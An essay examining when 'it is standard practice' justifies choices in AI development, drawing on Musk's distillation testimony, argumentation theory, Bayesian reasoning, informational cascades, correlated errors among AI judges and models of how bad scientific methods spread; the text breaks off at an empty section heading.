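# "It is standard practice" as a defence in AI development: when it holds and when it fails

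## What the defence "it is standard practice" claims

Someone who defends a decision as standard practice is claiming that most others in the field make the same decision. Doctors, accountants and engineers have long argued this way, and AI developers now do too, about the data they train on, the tests they run and the safeguards they leave out. The argument is sometimes good, because a field's habits can reflect more experience than any one member could gather. But people also copy each other or take the cheap option, so a common practice can be harmful. The strength of the defence depends on the practice and on what the person using it is trying to show.

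Elon Musk gave an example of this defence on 30 April 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, California. He had helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit, and was suing it over its move to for-profit status. During cross-examination, an OpenAI lawyer asked whether Musk's own AI company, xAI, had ever "distilled" technology from OpenAI. "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," Musk replied, according to TechRound, a news site that took the exchange from The New York Times. He also said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

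Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer of the cheaper model gains some of the stronger model's ability without paying for all the research and computing behind it.

Musk's answers do not all describe the same practice. Leading developers often distil their own large models into smaller versions for customers, as LatestLY pointed out in its account of the testimony, but using a competitor's model to catch up is far more controversial. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called distillation common but "less and less accepted". Validating a model ordinarily means checking it, for instance by having a second model grade its answers, and a company can do that without training on a rival's outputs. So even if every AI company validates its models with other AIs, they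 may not all distil their competitors' models. A mild or broad description of a practice will nearly always cover more companies than the act in dispute, so it is worth settling early exactly which practice is supposed to be standard.

### One appeal, three conclusions

Written out in full, the defence looks something like this:

- Most AI companies distil other companies' models.
- xAI distilled OpenAI's models.
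- What most companies in a field do is acceptable for any company in that field.
- Therefore, xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models was acceptable.

Musk made the claim about most companies and, with "partly", the admission about xAI. He left his listeners to fill in the general rule and the conclusion, though he may have meant only to describe the industry. Such gaps are normal. Henrike Jansen (2018), in *Ad populum arguments in a political context*, examined speeches by the Dutch anti-immigration politician Geert Wilders and found that he never concluded from his appeals to the people that his own view was correct. Listeners can draw at least three conclusions from an appeal to standard practice, because "acceptable" can mean at least three things.

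A developer can offer "it is standard practice" as evidence that the practice works, since so many companies would not distil, for example, unless distillation produced good models. It can also offer the defence as an excuse, meaning that a company is not to blame for doing what its competitors were doing, whatever the merits of the practice. Or it can claim permission, meaning that the people the practice affects have accepted it. Suppose a developer skips a safety test before releasing a model and replies to critics that its rivals skip the test too. The developer might mean that the test catches nothing, that it could not reasonably wait while others released, or that its customers know they are buying an untested product. These claims rest on different facts, so refuting one does not refute the others.

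Philosophers of argument have made similar distinctions. In *Arguments from Popularity*, Jan Albert van Laar (2023) considers someone who wants to ban a vaccine because most people favour a ban. The speaker might mean that the ban is the correct policy, or that it is the democratically legitimate one. A citizen can think the ban a mistake and still grant its legitimacy, so support for its legitimacy is not support for its correctness. Evidence that a practice is right differs from permission to follow it in the same way. Excuses are harder to classify. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno listed nine subtypes of the appeal to popular opinion, and labelled one a moral justification of the "excuse subtype". Van Laar declined to classify that one because he thought it wavers between a point about what is true and a point about what people are entitled to do. An excuse is probably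 better understood as a separate claim about the person who acted.

### Standard practice, best practice and formal standard

The defence is persuasive partly because people use "standard" to mean both what is usual and what is required. Standard practice is what most practitioners in a field do, whether or not anyone has tested it or written it down. For example, when an AI company releases a new model, it nearly always publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models.

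Best practice is what informed people recommend, which may differ from what most practitioners do. For example, statisticians recommend reporting a margin of error with a benchmark score, but many developers leave it out. American courts have dealt with this gap since at least the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, in which an appeals court held that a whole trade may lag behind what proper care requires. A formal standard is a written specification that a standards body or regulator has agreed on. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses.

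One company's policy can become standard practice quite quickly. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the end of May 2024. Having such a framework is now standard practice among the leading developers. That doesn't show that the frameworks require the right tests, which is a matter of best practice, or that they make models any safer.

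In the answers that Reuters and TechRound reported, Musk made a claim about what companies do and cited no recommendation or specification. If he could have pointed to a formal standard, he could at least have said that some organisation had considered the practice and approved it, and a critic could have looked up its reasons. A practice can become standard without anyone having to justify it, so there may be no reasons on record.

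### Why logic textbooks call the appeal a fallacy

Introductory logic courses tend to dismiss this kind of argument quickly. Texas State University's *Two Wrongs*, a teaching page on fallacies, puts "common practice" under the heading of "two wrongs make a right", the fallacy of trying to justify an act by pointing out that others do something similar. One of its examples is "Big deal! Lots of people cheat too." In another, a company criticised for its chemical storage facilities replies that the city's own landfill needs improvements as well, but the state of the landfill does not make the chemicals any safer.

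Most textbooks in Jansen's survey of the literature make a different complaint, concluding briefly that a widely held view can still be wrong. Their stock examples are the long-lived belief in a flat earth and the popularity of Hitler's ideas. This complaint is about treating popularity as evidence, not as an excuse, as in the cheating example.

Both complaints are correct as far as they go, but neither refutes the defence. Hardly any everyday argument guarantees its conclusion, so the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason to reject this one. Jansen asks whether it doesn't count for something that a large majority of climate scientists see evidence of global warming. The cheating example is also limited, because everyone already agrees that cheating is wrong. People disagree about whether distillation is wrong, so a critic who answers "two wrongs don't make a right" assumes what they needed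 to prove. The "two wrongs" label also doesn't cover cases where the affected people have agreed to the act, since it may then not be wrong.

### Walton's scheme and its critical questions

Walton preferred to treat such arguments as defeasible, meaning they hold until someone gives a good enough reason against them. "Birds fly, so this bird flies" is a sensible inference about an unseen bird, but it fails if the bird turns out to be a penguin. Godden and Walton (2007) describe argumentation schemes as stereotypical patterns of this kind of reasoning. Using a scheme successfully creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects. According to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the commitments of AI agents easier to audit, there are about sixty schemes, each with critical questions that identify how the presumption can fail.

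One of the schemes is the argument from popular practice. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), a paper that takes up Walton's schemes for work with language models, gives it in a form that comes to this:

- Major premise: A is a popular practice among people who know what is and is not acceptable where A is concerned.
- Minor premise: The popularity of A among such people gives a reason to think that A is acceptable.
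- Conclusion: A is acceptable in this case.

The major premise is stricter than the everyday version of the defence, because it requires that A is done by people who know what is acceptable in the matter, not just by many people. AI developers know a good deal about whether distillation produces a capable model. But they are interested parties, so their habits are a poor guide to whether distillation wrongs the company whose model they copy.

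The critical questions cover the same points. The main one is what grounds there are for thinking the majority is justified in accepting the practice; van Laar quotes this question from Walton, Reed and Macagno. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) words it a little more narrowly, as whether people are justified in accepting the practice as "a prudent course of action". *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to generate such questions by machine, adapts Walton's list and includes two more: whether the practice is widespread enough to count as popular, and whether there are reasons to think it flawed despite its popularity.

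Musk's answers leave all of these open. The court had only his word for how widespread the practice is. Companies that distil a rival's model have some reason to keep quiet about it, so an outsider can't confirm the figure or rule it out. He gave no reason to think the companies were justified. Anthropic has warned that distilled models can lack safeguards against misuse, a flaw that a company might well overlook if it judged the practice only by the quality of the resulting model.

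Scholars disagree about how much an objector has to do at this stage. Walton and his co-authors hold that a person who rejects the presumption must argue against it, while van Laar, in earlier work with Erik Krabbe, asked only for some explanation of why the person does not accept it. The difference matters in AI because critics outside a company can rarely see its training data or internal test results. If they had to prove a practice harmful before the company had to say anything more in its favour, many practices would survive because nobody outside could examine them.

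Some philosophers also think Walton is too generous. Lumer, of the University of Siena, values how close the schemes are to real arguments, but objects that Walton never developed them systematically to lead people to true beliefs and correct choices, and that many are fallacious as a result. By 2008, David Godden was arguing that Walton's reasonable examples of appeals to popularity get their strength from additional premises. In Jansen's reconstruction of the climate case, the argument depends on the premise that the scientists are experts who base their conclusions on research, and without it little remains except the number of scientists who agree.

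This last disagreement is partly about where the extra premise belongs. Godden leaves it outside the argument from popularity, Walton includes it, and van Laar treats it as a separate argument that supports the main one. All three would tell a developer who cites standard practice to say more. Van Laar adds that citing even a reliable majority gives an objector no insight into why the majority is right, and usually does not address the worry that made her object. For example, if someone complains that a company copied a rival's work against the rival's wishes, telling her how many other companies do the same does not address the rival's wishes.

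### What each conclusion needs

The missing premise depends on the conclusion. The appeal works as evidence only if companies chose the practice because of its results, so that fewer would use it if it failed. Musk's claim could give some support of this kind, although the lawyer had not asked him whether distillation works. If AI companies do generally distil each other's models, doing so probably helps them build good ones.

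The defence works as an excuse only if the company had no reasonable alternative, for instance because holding back would have seriously hurt it without sparing anyone harm. (*When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, a business-ethics paper from 2015, proposes five conditions under which common conduct can make an act right, which is a related but stronger claim.) Musk's answers are most naturally read as an excuse. TechRound reported that he also described xAI as a relatively small player with a few hundred employees. That could support an argument about competitive pressure, but in the reported answers he did not make one or claim that xAI would have fallen hopelessly behind without OpenAI's outputs.

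The people affected by a practice have permitted it only if they knew about it, were free to refuse it and went along with it. In an example from Van Laar, popularity comes close to settling a question by itself. If almost everyone in the Netherlands wanted to replace Dutch with Frisian as the national language, and nobody abroad with a stake in the matter objected, the change could be right simply because they wanted it. The example works because the people in favour would have to live with the result. People who appeal to standard practice usually count those who carry it out, who may not be the people it harms. In Musk's case the two groups overlap, since the companies that lose from distillation are AI companies too, and if they all distilled each other without complaint, one might infer a tacit bargain, as among poker players who all bluff. However, OpenAI has refused in writing, since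 its terms of service prohibit using its systems' outputs to train competing models.

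## When wide adoption is evidence that a practice works

How much a practice's popularity counts in its favour depends on how much less popular it would have been had it failed. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

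odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a practice does what its users want, and the evidence is that the practice has become standard.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a practice is sound, and that in this field 60% of sound practices become standard, compared with 40% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so learning that the practice is standard moves her odds to 1.5 to 1. Her confidence that it is sound rises from 50% to only 60%.

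Now suppose users quickly find out when a practice fails and drop it, so that only 10% of unsound practices become standard. The likelihood ratio is then 60/10, or 6, and her confidence rises to 6/7, about 86%. The practice is as popular as before, but she has more reason to trust it because users in this field are better at dropping practices that fail.

These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI development. But they illustrate why someone who cites standard practice needs to argue that unsound practices rarely become standard in the field. Unsound practices become standard more often when companies imitate successful rivals, and trials of established medical treatments have found enough failures to suggest that this can be common even among trained professionals. The starting odds matter too. Someone who thought only one practice in five was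 sound would start at odds of 1 to 4, and even a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise her confidence to only 60%.

If every AI company used distillation, that would probably be decent evidence that it produces capable models, because a company can soon see whether the distilled model scores better and can stop if it doesn't. But if every company skipped a safety test, that would be very weak evidence that the test was unnecessary, since a company might go years without an accident whether or not the test was useful.

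### Followers who add no evidence

Each company's adoption of a practice is separate evidence that the practice is sound only if the company decided independently. Suppose a single company adopts 60% of the sound practices it considers and 40% of the unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If ten companies decide independently and all adopt a practice, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and an observer who began at even odds should be 98% confident that the practice is sound. If nine of them copied the tenth, they would have adopted the practice whether or not it was sound, so the likelihood ratio for all ten is still 1.5 and the observer should be only 60% confident.

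Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the general argument. He was asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she should side with the larger group. His example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The guru's belief in some hypothesis H may be good evidence for H. To find what a follower adds, Goldman compared two probabilities:

- the probability that the follower believes H, given that the guru believes it and H is true
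- the probability that the follower believes H, given that the guru believes it and H is false

To update the odds that the guru is right, we multiply them by the probability that the follower agrees when the guru is right, divided by the probability that he agrees when the guru is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

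A follower does add evidence if he might have caught the guru's mistake. He might have run his own experiment, or listened to the guru's reasons, looked for objections the guru had missed, and found that none held up. Goldman concluded that a small group of reliable people who think independently can outweigh a larger group who don't. He also warned that experts who never influence each other may still share a teacher or an interest in the outcome. In one study he cited, 38% of reports on cancer drugs sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-sponsored reports shared an incentive, so a layperson who counted each one as independent evidence would have overestimated the support for the drugs.

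Other philosophers think Goldman dismissed followers too quickly. In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady rejected the principle behind the guru example and gave a qualified defence of trusting the more widely held view. Alves and Posselt explain his main counterexample in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate. Sensible people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about weather but may know how accurate his past forecasts were, so their trust in him is a reason to trust him more.

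Jennifer Lackey made a similar argument in 2013. She distinguished someone who parrots a source from someone who relies on it "autonomously", checking that the source is reliable and watching for signs of error. Lackey held that an autonomous follower's belief adds support even if it rests entirely on the source. She agreed that someone who parrots a source adds none, but argued that this is because he isn't thinking rationally, so we don't need a special rule about dependence to discount his belief.

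A numerical example suggests that Goldman and Coady disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a small developer adopts a large laboratory's training method after looking into the laboratory's record. An observer thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be a careful judge of methods, right 90% of the time, or a guesser, right half the time. If she has only the laboratory's endorsement, she should be 70% confident in the method. Suppose also that the small developer, after checking, approves 80% of careful laboratories and 20% of guessers. When it follows the laboratory, she should think the laboratory 80% likely to be careful, which raises her confidence in the method to 82%. So Coady is right that the small developer's adoption counts as evidence. But it also passes Goldman's test, because, given what the observer knows, the small developer is more likely to follow the laboratory when the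 laboratory is right (59%) than when it is wrong (30%). Coady's conclusion holds while she is still finding out how reliable the laboratory is, and once she knows, Goldman's does.

No matter how many developers check the laboratory's record and approve, their approval cannot raise confidence in the method above 90%, because even a careful laboratory is wrong 10% of the time.

Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), used a similar limit to argue against Lackey. He imagined a woman called Dawn who tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. The others are as rational and well informed as Dawn, but their agreement counts for no more than her opinion, because they all used the same method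 and anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest. Barnett proposed counting two opinions as one if one makes the other completely predictable.

AI developers often judge new methods by the same few benchmarks. If a benchmark is misleading, twenty laboratories could each test a method honestly, find that it raises the score, and wrongly conclude that it works.

### The effective number of opinions

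Most real cases fall somewhere between blind copying and complete independence. Statisticians have a simple formula for them, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. If n sources are about equally reliable, and r is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number of independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r must be between the sources' errors. It is 0 if one source's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Good laboratories will tend to agree on sound practices because the practices are sound, and that agreement doesn't weaken the evidence.

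For 20 laboratories whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), which is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. So twenty laboratories are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Adding more hardly helps:

| Correlation between errors | 5 laboratories | 20 laboratories | 100 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
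| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of laboratories grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With a correlation of r = 0.1, the effective number stays below ten however many laboratories there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of estimates with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

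The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no decisions like adopting a practice. Even as a rough guide, it makes a large difference. If each laboratory's choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, twenty independent adopters would justify near certainty, but an effective number of 1.9 justifies only about 68% confidence.

### How a crowd can settle on the wrong choice

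The correlation is an input to the formula. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can produce it. In an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. People in the model do this because it is the best use of what they can see, not because they are lazy or want to fit in.

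In the basic version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. In AI, the people could be laboratories deciding whether to adopt a training method, and each private signal could be the result of a small trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time.

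Laboratory A has only its own trial as evidence, so it adopts the method if the trial was positive and rejects it otherwise. Suppose A adopts it. Laboratory B can then infer that A's trial was positive. If B's own trial was also positive, B adopts the method. If B's trial was negative, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin.

Suppose B also adopts. Laboratory C knows that A had a positive result and that B either had one too or won a coin toss. Before looking at its own trial, C should think the method 75% likely to be good. A negative result would lower that to 57%, which is still better than even, so C adopts the method whatever its trial found. Laboratory D knows that C would have adopted either way, so it learns nothing from C's choice. D is then in the same position as C was and also adopts, as does every laboratory after it. A thousand laboratories may end up using the method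 because of one or two trials.

The same thing happens in reverse if A and B both reject the method. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and C is in the same position A was.

Under these rules, if the method is good, about 25% of cascades are wrong. A's trial is positive 70% of the time, and B then adopts 85% of the time (70% from a positive trial, 15% from the coin), so both adopt with probability 59.5%. Both reject with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the next pair faces the same odds. Of every 79 pairs that start a cascade, 19.5 therefore start the wrong one. A cascade nearly always begins early, since the chance that ten laboratories go by without one is about 0.04%. Once it has begun, the number of laboratories that join doesn't change the chance that it is wrong. A single laboratory that trusted its own trial would be wrong 30% of the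 time, so the whole industry does only slightly better.

The crowd does far better if its members decide without seeing each other's choices. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if the voters are each right more often than not and vote independently. If 101 laboratories ran the same 70% trials and each voted on its own result alone, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. The trials are just as accurate in the cascade, but nearly all of them have no effect there, because each laboratory from C onwards acts as it would have done without one.

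Real groups fall between these extremes. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2012) called the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones. In *Jury Theorems*, they also argue that independence and competence conflict. That seems right for experts, who usually become competent by studying the same evidence as everyone else and so make the same mistakes when it is flawed.

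The cascade model leaves out what adopters learn from using what they adopted, and it reduces each decision to yes or no, which hides how strong the evidence was. Bikhchandani and his co-authors note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. They also compared their model with one in which people can see all the earlier signals, and found that a long enough series of contrary results then changes everyone's behaviour. So a laboratory that publishes its trial results, including the bad ones, helps the next laboratory more than one that only announces which method it uses.

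### Why new evidence can break a cascade

A cascade rests on the evidence of the first few people to join it, so it is weaker than its size suggests. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can break it. In the example above, everyone who follows A and B is 75% confident, however long the cascade has run. Suppose someone publishes a test that counts against the method, and tests of that kind are right just 57% of the time. A laboratory with a negative trial of its own now has slightly more reason to reject the method than to adopt it. Laboratories start acting on their own trials again, which makes their choices informative.

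The crowd may still return to the method, but repeated public evidence makes that less likely if the method is bad. In the paper's example, where signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time if there is no public information. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

A possible real case comes from a New Mexico village where 84 farmers grew corn in the 1940s. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of farmers planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, when a survey would have found that it was standard practice. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

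Conformity is harder to reverse when it has other causes. If people use a technology because everyone else's equipment works with it, or follow a practice because the group punishes dissenters, each new adopter makes it harder to abandon. So a practice may survive bad news because it is sound or because its users cannot give it up.

### How independent are AI laboratories?

AI laboratories pick up practices from each other in many ways. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, in a 2017 paper. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. An observer should therefore not count the three companies' use of the method as three separate discoveries. But each company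 has since had years to find out how well the method works for it, and its decision to keep using the method is some evidence of the kind Goldman allowed.

Shared code and suppliers also spread habits. In 2020, OpenAI announced that it was standardising on PyTorch, a machine-learning library developed at Facebook. Many laboratories train their models on Nvidia's chips, which gives them a reason to prefer methods that run fast on those chips. A laboratory might drop an unusual method because it runs slowly on them, and others with the same chips would drop it for the same reason. Because their agreement would reflect the hardware, it would be weak evidence about whether the method could work.

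Nobody appears to have measured how strongly laboratories' decisions about their practices are correlated, but researchers have measured a related correlation, between the mistakes made by different companies' models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 1,000 problems in which they had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli marked the answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, nine models with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

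The nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine equally accurate independent models.

These results bear on Musk's remark about validating one AI with others, because a developer that asks several companies' models to check its own may be getting far fewer separate opinions than it thinks. Using more models doesn't seem to solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tried 32 models on problems from the same collection and found only about two effective votes when they scored answers as right or wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that a panel of 21 AI judges checking product descriptions for online shops was equivalent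 to about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from the same one. The panel still beat each of its members, so a few effective votes can be better than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, also had more similar errors. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is.

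It is harder to say how much of this comes from copying. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that shared public web data, similar training on human feedback and similar model designs may be responsible. But some of that correlation would appear even between entirely separate forecasters, because when a very unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected, since some questions are hard for every model. Kohli did allow for difficulty, as measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and most of the panel's shortfall remained. But that correction may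 be incomplete, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every model.

None of these correlations can be assumed to hold for laboratories' decisions. Two companies could build models with similar flaws but choose their safety tests independently, or build quite different models but copy each other's release policies. The studies do show that different company names, and even different designs, are weak evidence of independence. If laboratories' judgements about a practice were as closely correlated as the models' errors in Kohli's study, twenty judgements would provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent ones.

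The order in which laboratories adopt a practice also matters. In the cascade model, if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else should copy that choice immediately, even if the first person's information is only slightly more accurate than their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that later people would be better off if the first person were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second person would then use their own evidence. Something similar could happen in AI if smaller developers assume that a leading laboratory has tested whatever it does. The leading laboratory may well know more than they do, but an observer who then finds the practice at twenty companies has learned only what one laboratory concluded and what the others knew about its judgement.

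An outsider usually can't tell how many of the companies that follow a practice tested it for themselves. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, worked out what a very cautious person should do when she understands each source on its own but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. When she is choosing between two actions and there are two possible states of the world, she gets the best guaranteed result by using a single source and ignoring the others. That is a rule for the worst case, and most people will reasonably give some weight to the number of companies. But a developer who wants more credit than that for citing twenty companies should be able to say which of them tested the practice for themselves.

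## Why practices become standard whether or not they work

A practice can be well tested even if none of its users set out to test it. If families or companies with bad methods do worse and disappear, the methods that remain will tend to be good ones, and newcomers can benefit from copying them without knowing why they work. But a method can also spread because it wins its users promotion, reassures their customers or suits the machines they already own. How strongly a practice's popularity suggests that it works therefore depends on why it spread.

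### Manioc and the case for trusting tradition

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives probably the best argument for following a practice that nobody can explain. Bitter varieties of manioc (cassava), a starchy root eaten throughout the tropics, grow well even in poor soil, partly because they release cyanide, which keeps insects away. In a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich explains that unprocessed manioc can taste fine but slowly poison people who eat it for years. Doctors have linked this poisoning to paralysis of the legs, thyroid problems and weakened immunity.

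The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon avoid cyanide poisoning by processing the roots over several days. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them for two days before eating. Few of these people have seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody skips the steps. They regard the procedure simply as what they have always done.

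In a passage quoted in *Cassavas*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, Henrich imagines a mother who experiments with how she prepares cassava. She finds that a much shorter process also removes the bitter taste, so she adopts it and has more time for other work. Years or decades later, her family begins to fall ill. Henrich calls the steps of the traditional process "causally opaque", meaning that a person can't easily work out what each one does. The mother's experiment was sensible, but she judged the result by taste and couldn't taste what made her family ill.

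Societies in the Americas that have depended on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic poisoning. Henrich contrasts them with Africa, where Portuguese traders introduced the plant without the Amazonian processing methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in some regions. The comparison suggests that the traditional methods help prevent poisoning, and that people don't quickly reinvent them.

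In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin challenge Henrich's use of the case as evidence that people tend to blindly copy traditions they don't understand. If cooks judge a root's safety partly by its bitterness, for example, they are using some evidence of their own. Their agreement would then be more informative than blind copying, although the tradition could still contain knowledge that no single cook has.

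Several conditions made this tradition trustworthy. The people who processed the roots also ate them, so a household with a bad method suffered for it. Healthy families were more likely to raise children who carried on their methods, and neighbours had good reason to copy those families. Learners copied the whole procedure, including the steps that seemed pointless. The plant and its poison stayed much the same for thousands of years, so even an illness that takes decades to appear had time to affect which methods survived.

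AI development has few of these features. Developers often replace their methods within a year or two, before any slow harm could show up. And if a company leaves out a safeguard and a criminal uses its model to defraud someone, the victim is probably someone outside the company. A newcomer should still hesitate to drop a step whose purpose she doesn't understand, as Chesterton's fence advises. But the reasons for trusting the Tukanoans' recipe are mostly specific to manioc, and anyone who extends them to a training method has to show that bad training methods also disappear.

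### When careers reward the wrong result

Scientists can keep using a bad method for decades if it helps their careers. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a computer model to show how this could happen without anyone cheating.

The model has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses and try to publish the results. Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory can always publish a positive result about a new hypothesis and can never publish a negative one. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. Effort slows a laboratory down, and in each round it starts a study with probability

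h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Effort also reduces false positives, which are positive results for false hypotheses. If W is the laboratory's power, meaning the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. These formulas are enough to work out what a laboratory gains from carelessness, if it tests only new hypotheses and its power stays at 0.8:

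| Effort | Chance of starting a study in a round | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers. It makes slightly more true discoveries because it runs more studies, but it also publishes far more false ones.

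After each round, the model draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten at random again, and the one that has earned the most from its publications becomes the parent of a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes, much as a student takes habits from a successful supervisor. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model 50 times for each setting, with a million rounds in each run. With power held constant, effort fell towards the minimum and most published findings became false. This happened without any laboratory deciding to lower its standards, because careless laboratories were chosen as parents more often.

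Replicating other laboratories' results did not stop effort from falling. In one version of the model, laboratories began by spending 1% of their studies on replications, which were always publishable and earned half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. The replication rate rose to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. With that much checking, careful laboratories can do better on average, but a few careless ones escape detection by luck and end up with the most publications. Their methods spread because selection in the model favours top performers.

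Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small real effect, and this did not improve over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to the problem in 1962. The finding fits the model, but it could have other causes, such as the cost of recruiting more participants.

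The result depends on publications being almost all that matters in hiring. Smaldino and McElreath accept that hiring committees often care about the quality of research too, and that this may be enough to maintain standards in some fields. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) presents a model in which laboratories can also spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses more likely to be true. Good methods can prevail in that model. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a different mechanism, in which tenured scientists favour candidates who share their approach. A false approach can then survive if the evidence available for tenure decisions is too weak to expose it.

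The same thing could happen in AI research. If researchers get jobs by topping benchmarks, methods that raise scores will spread, including those that don't make the models more useful.

### Copying to look respectable

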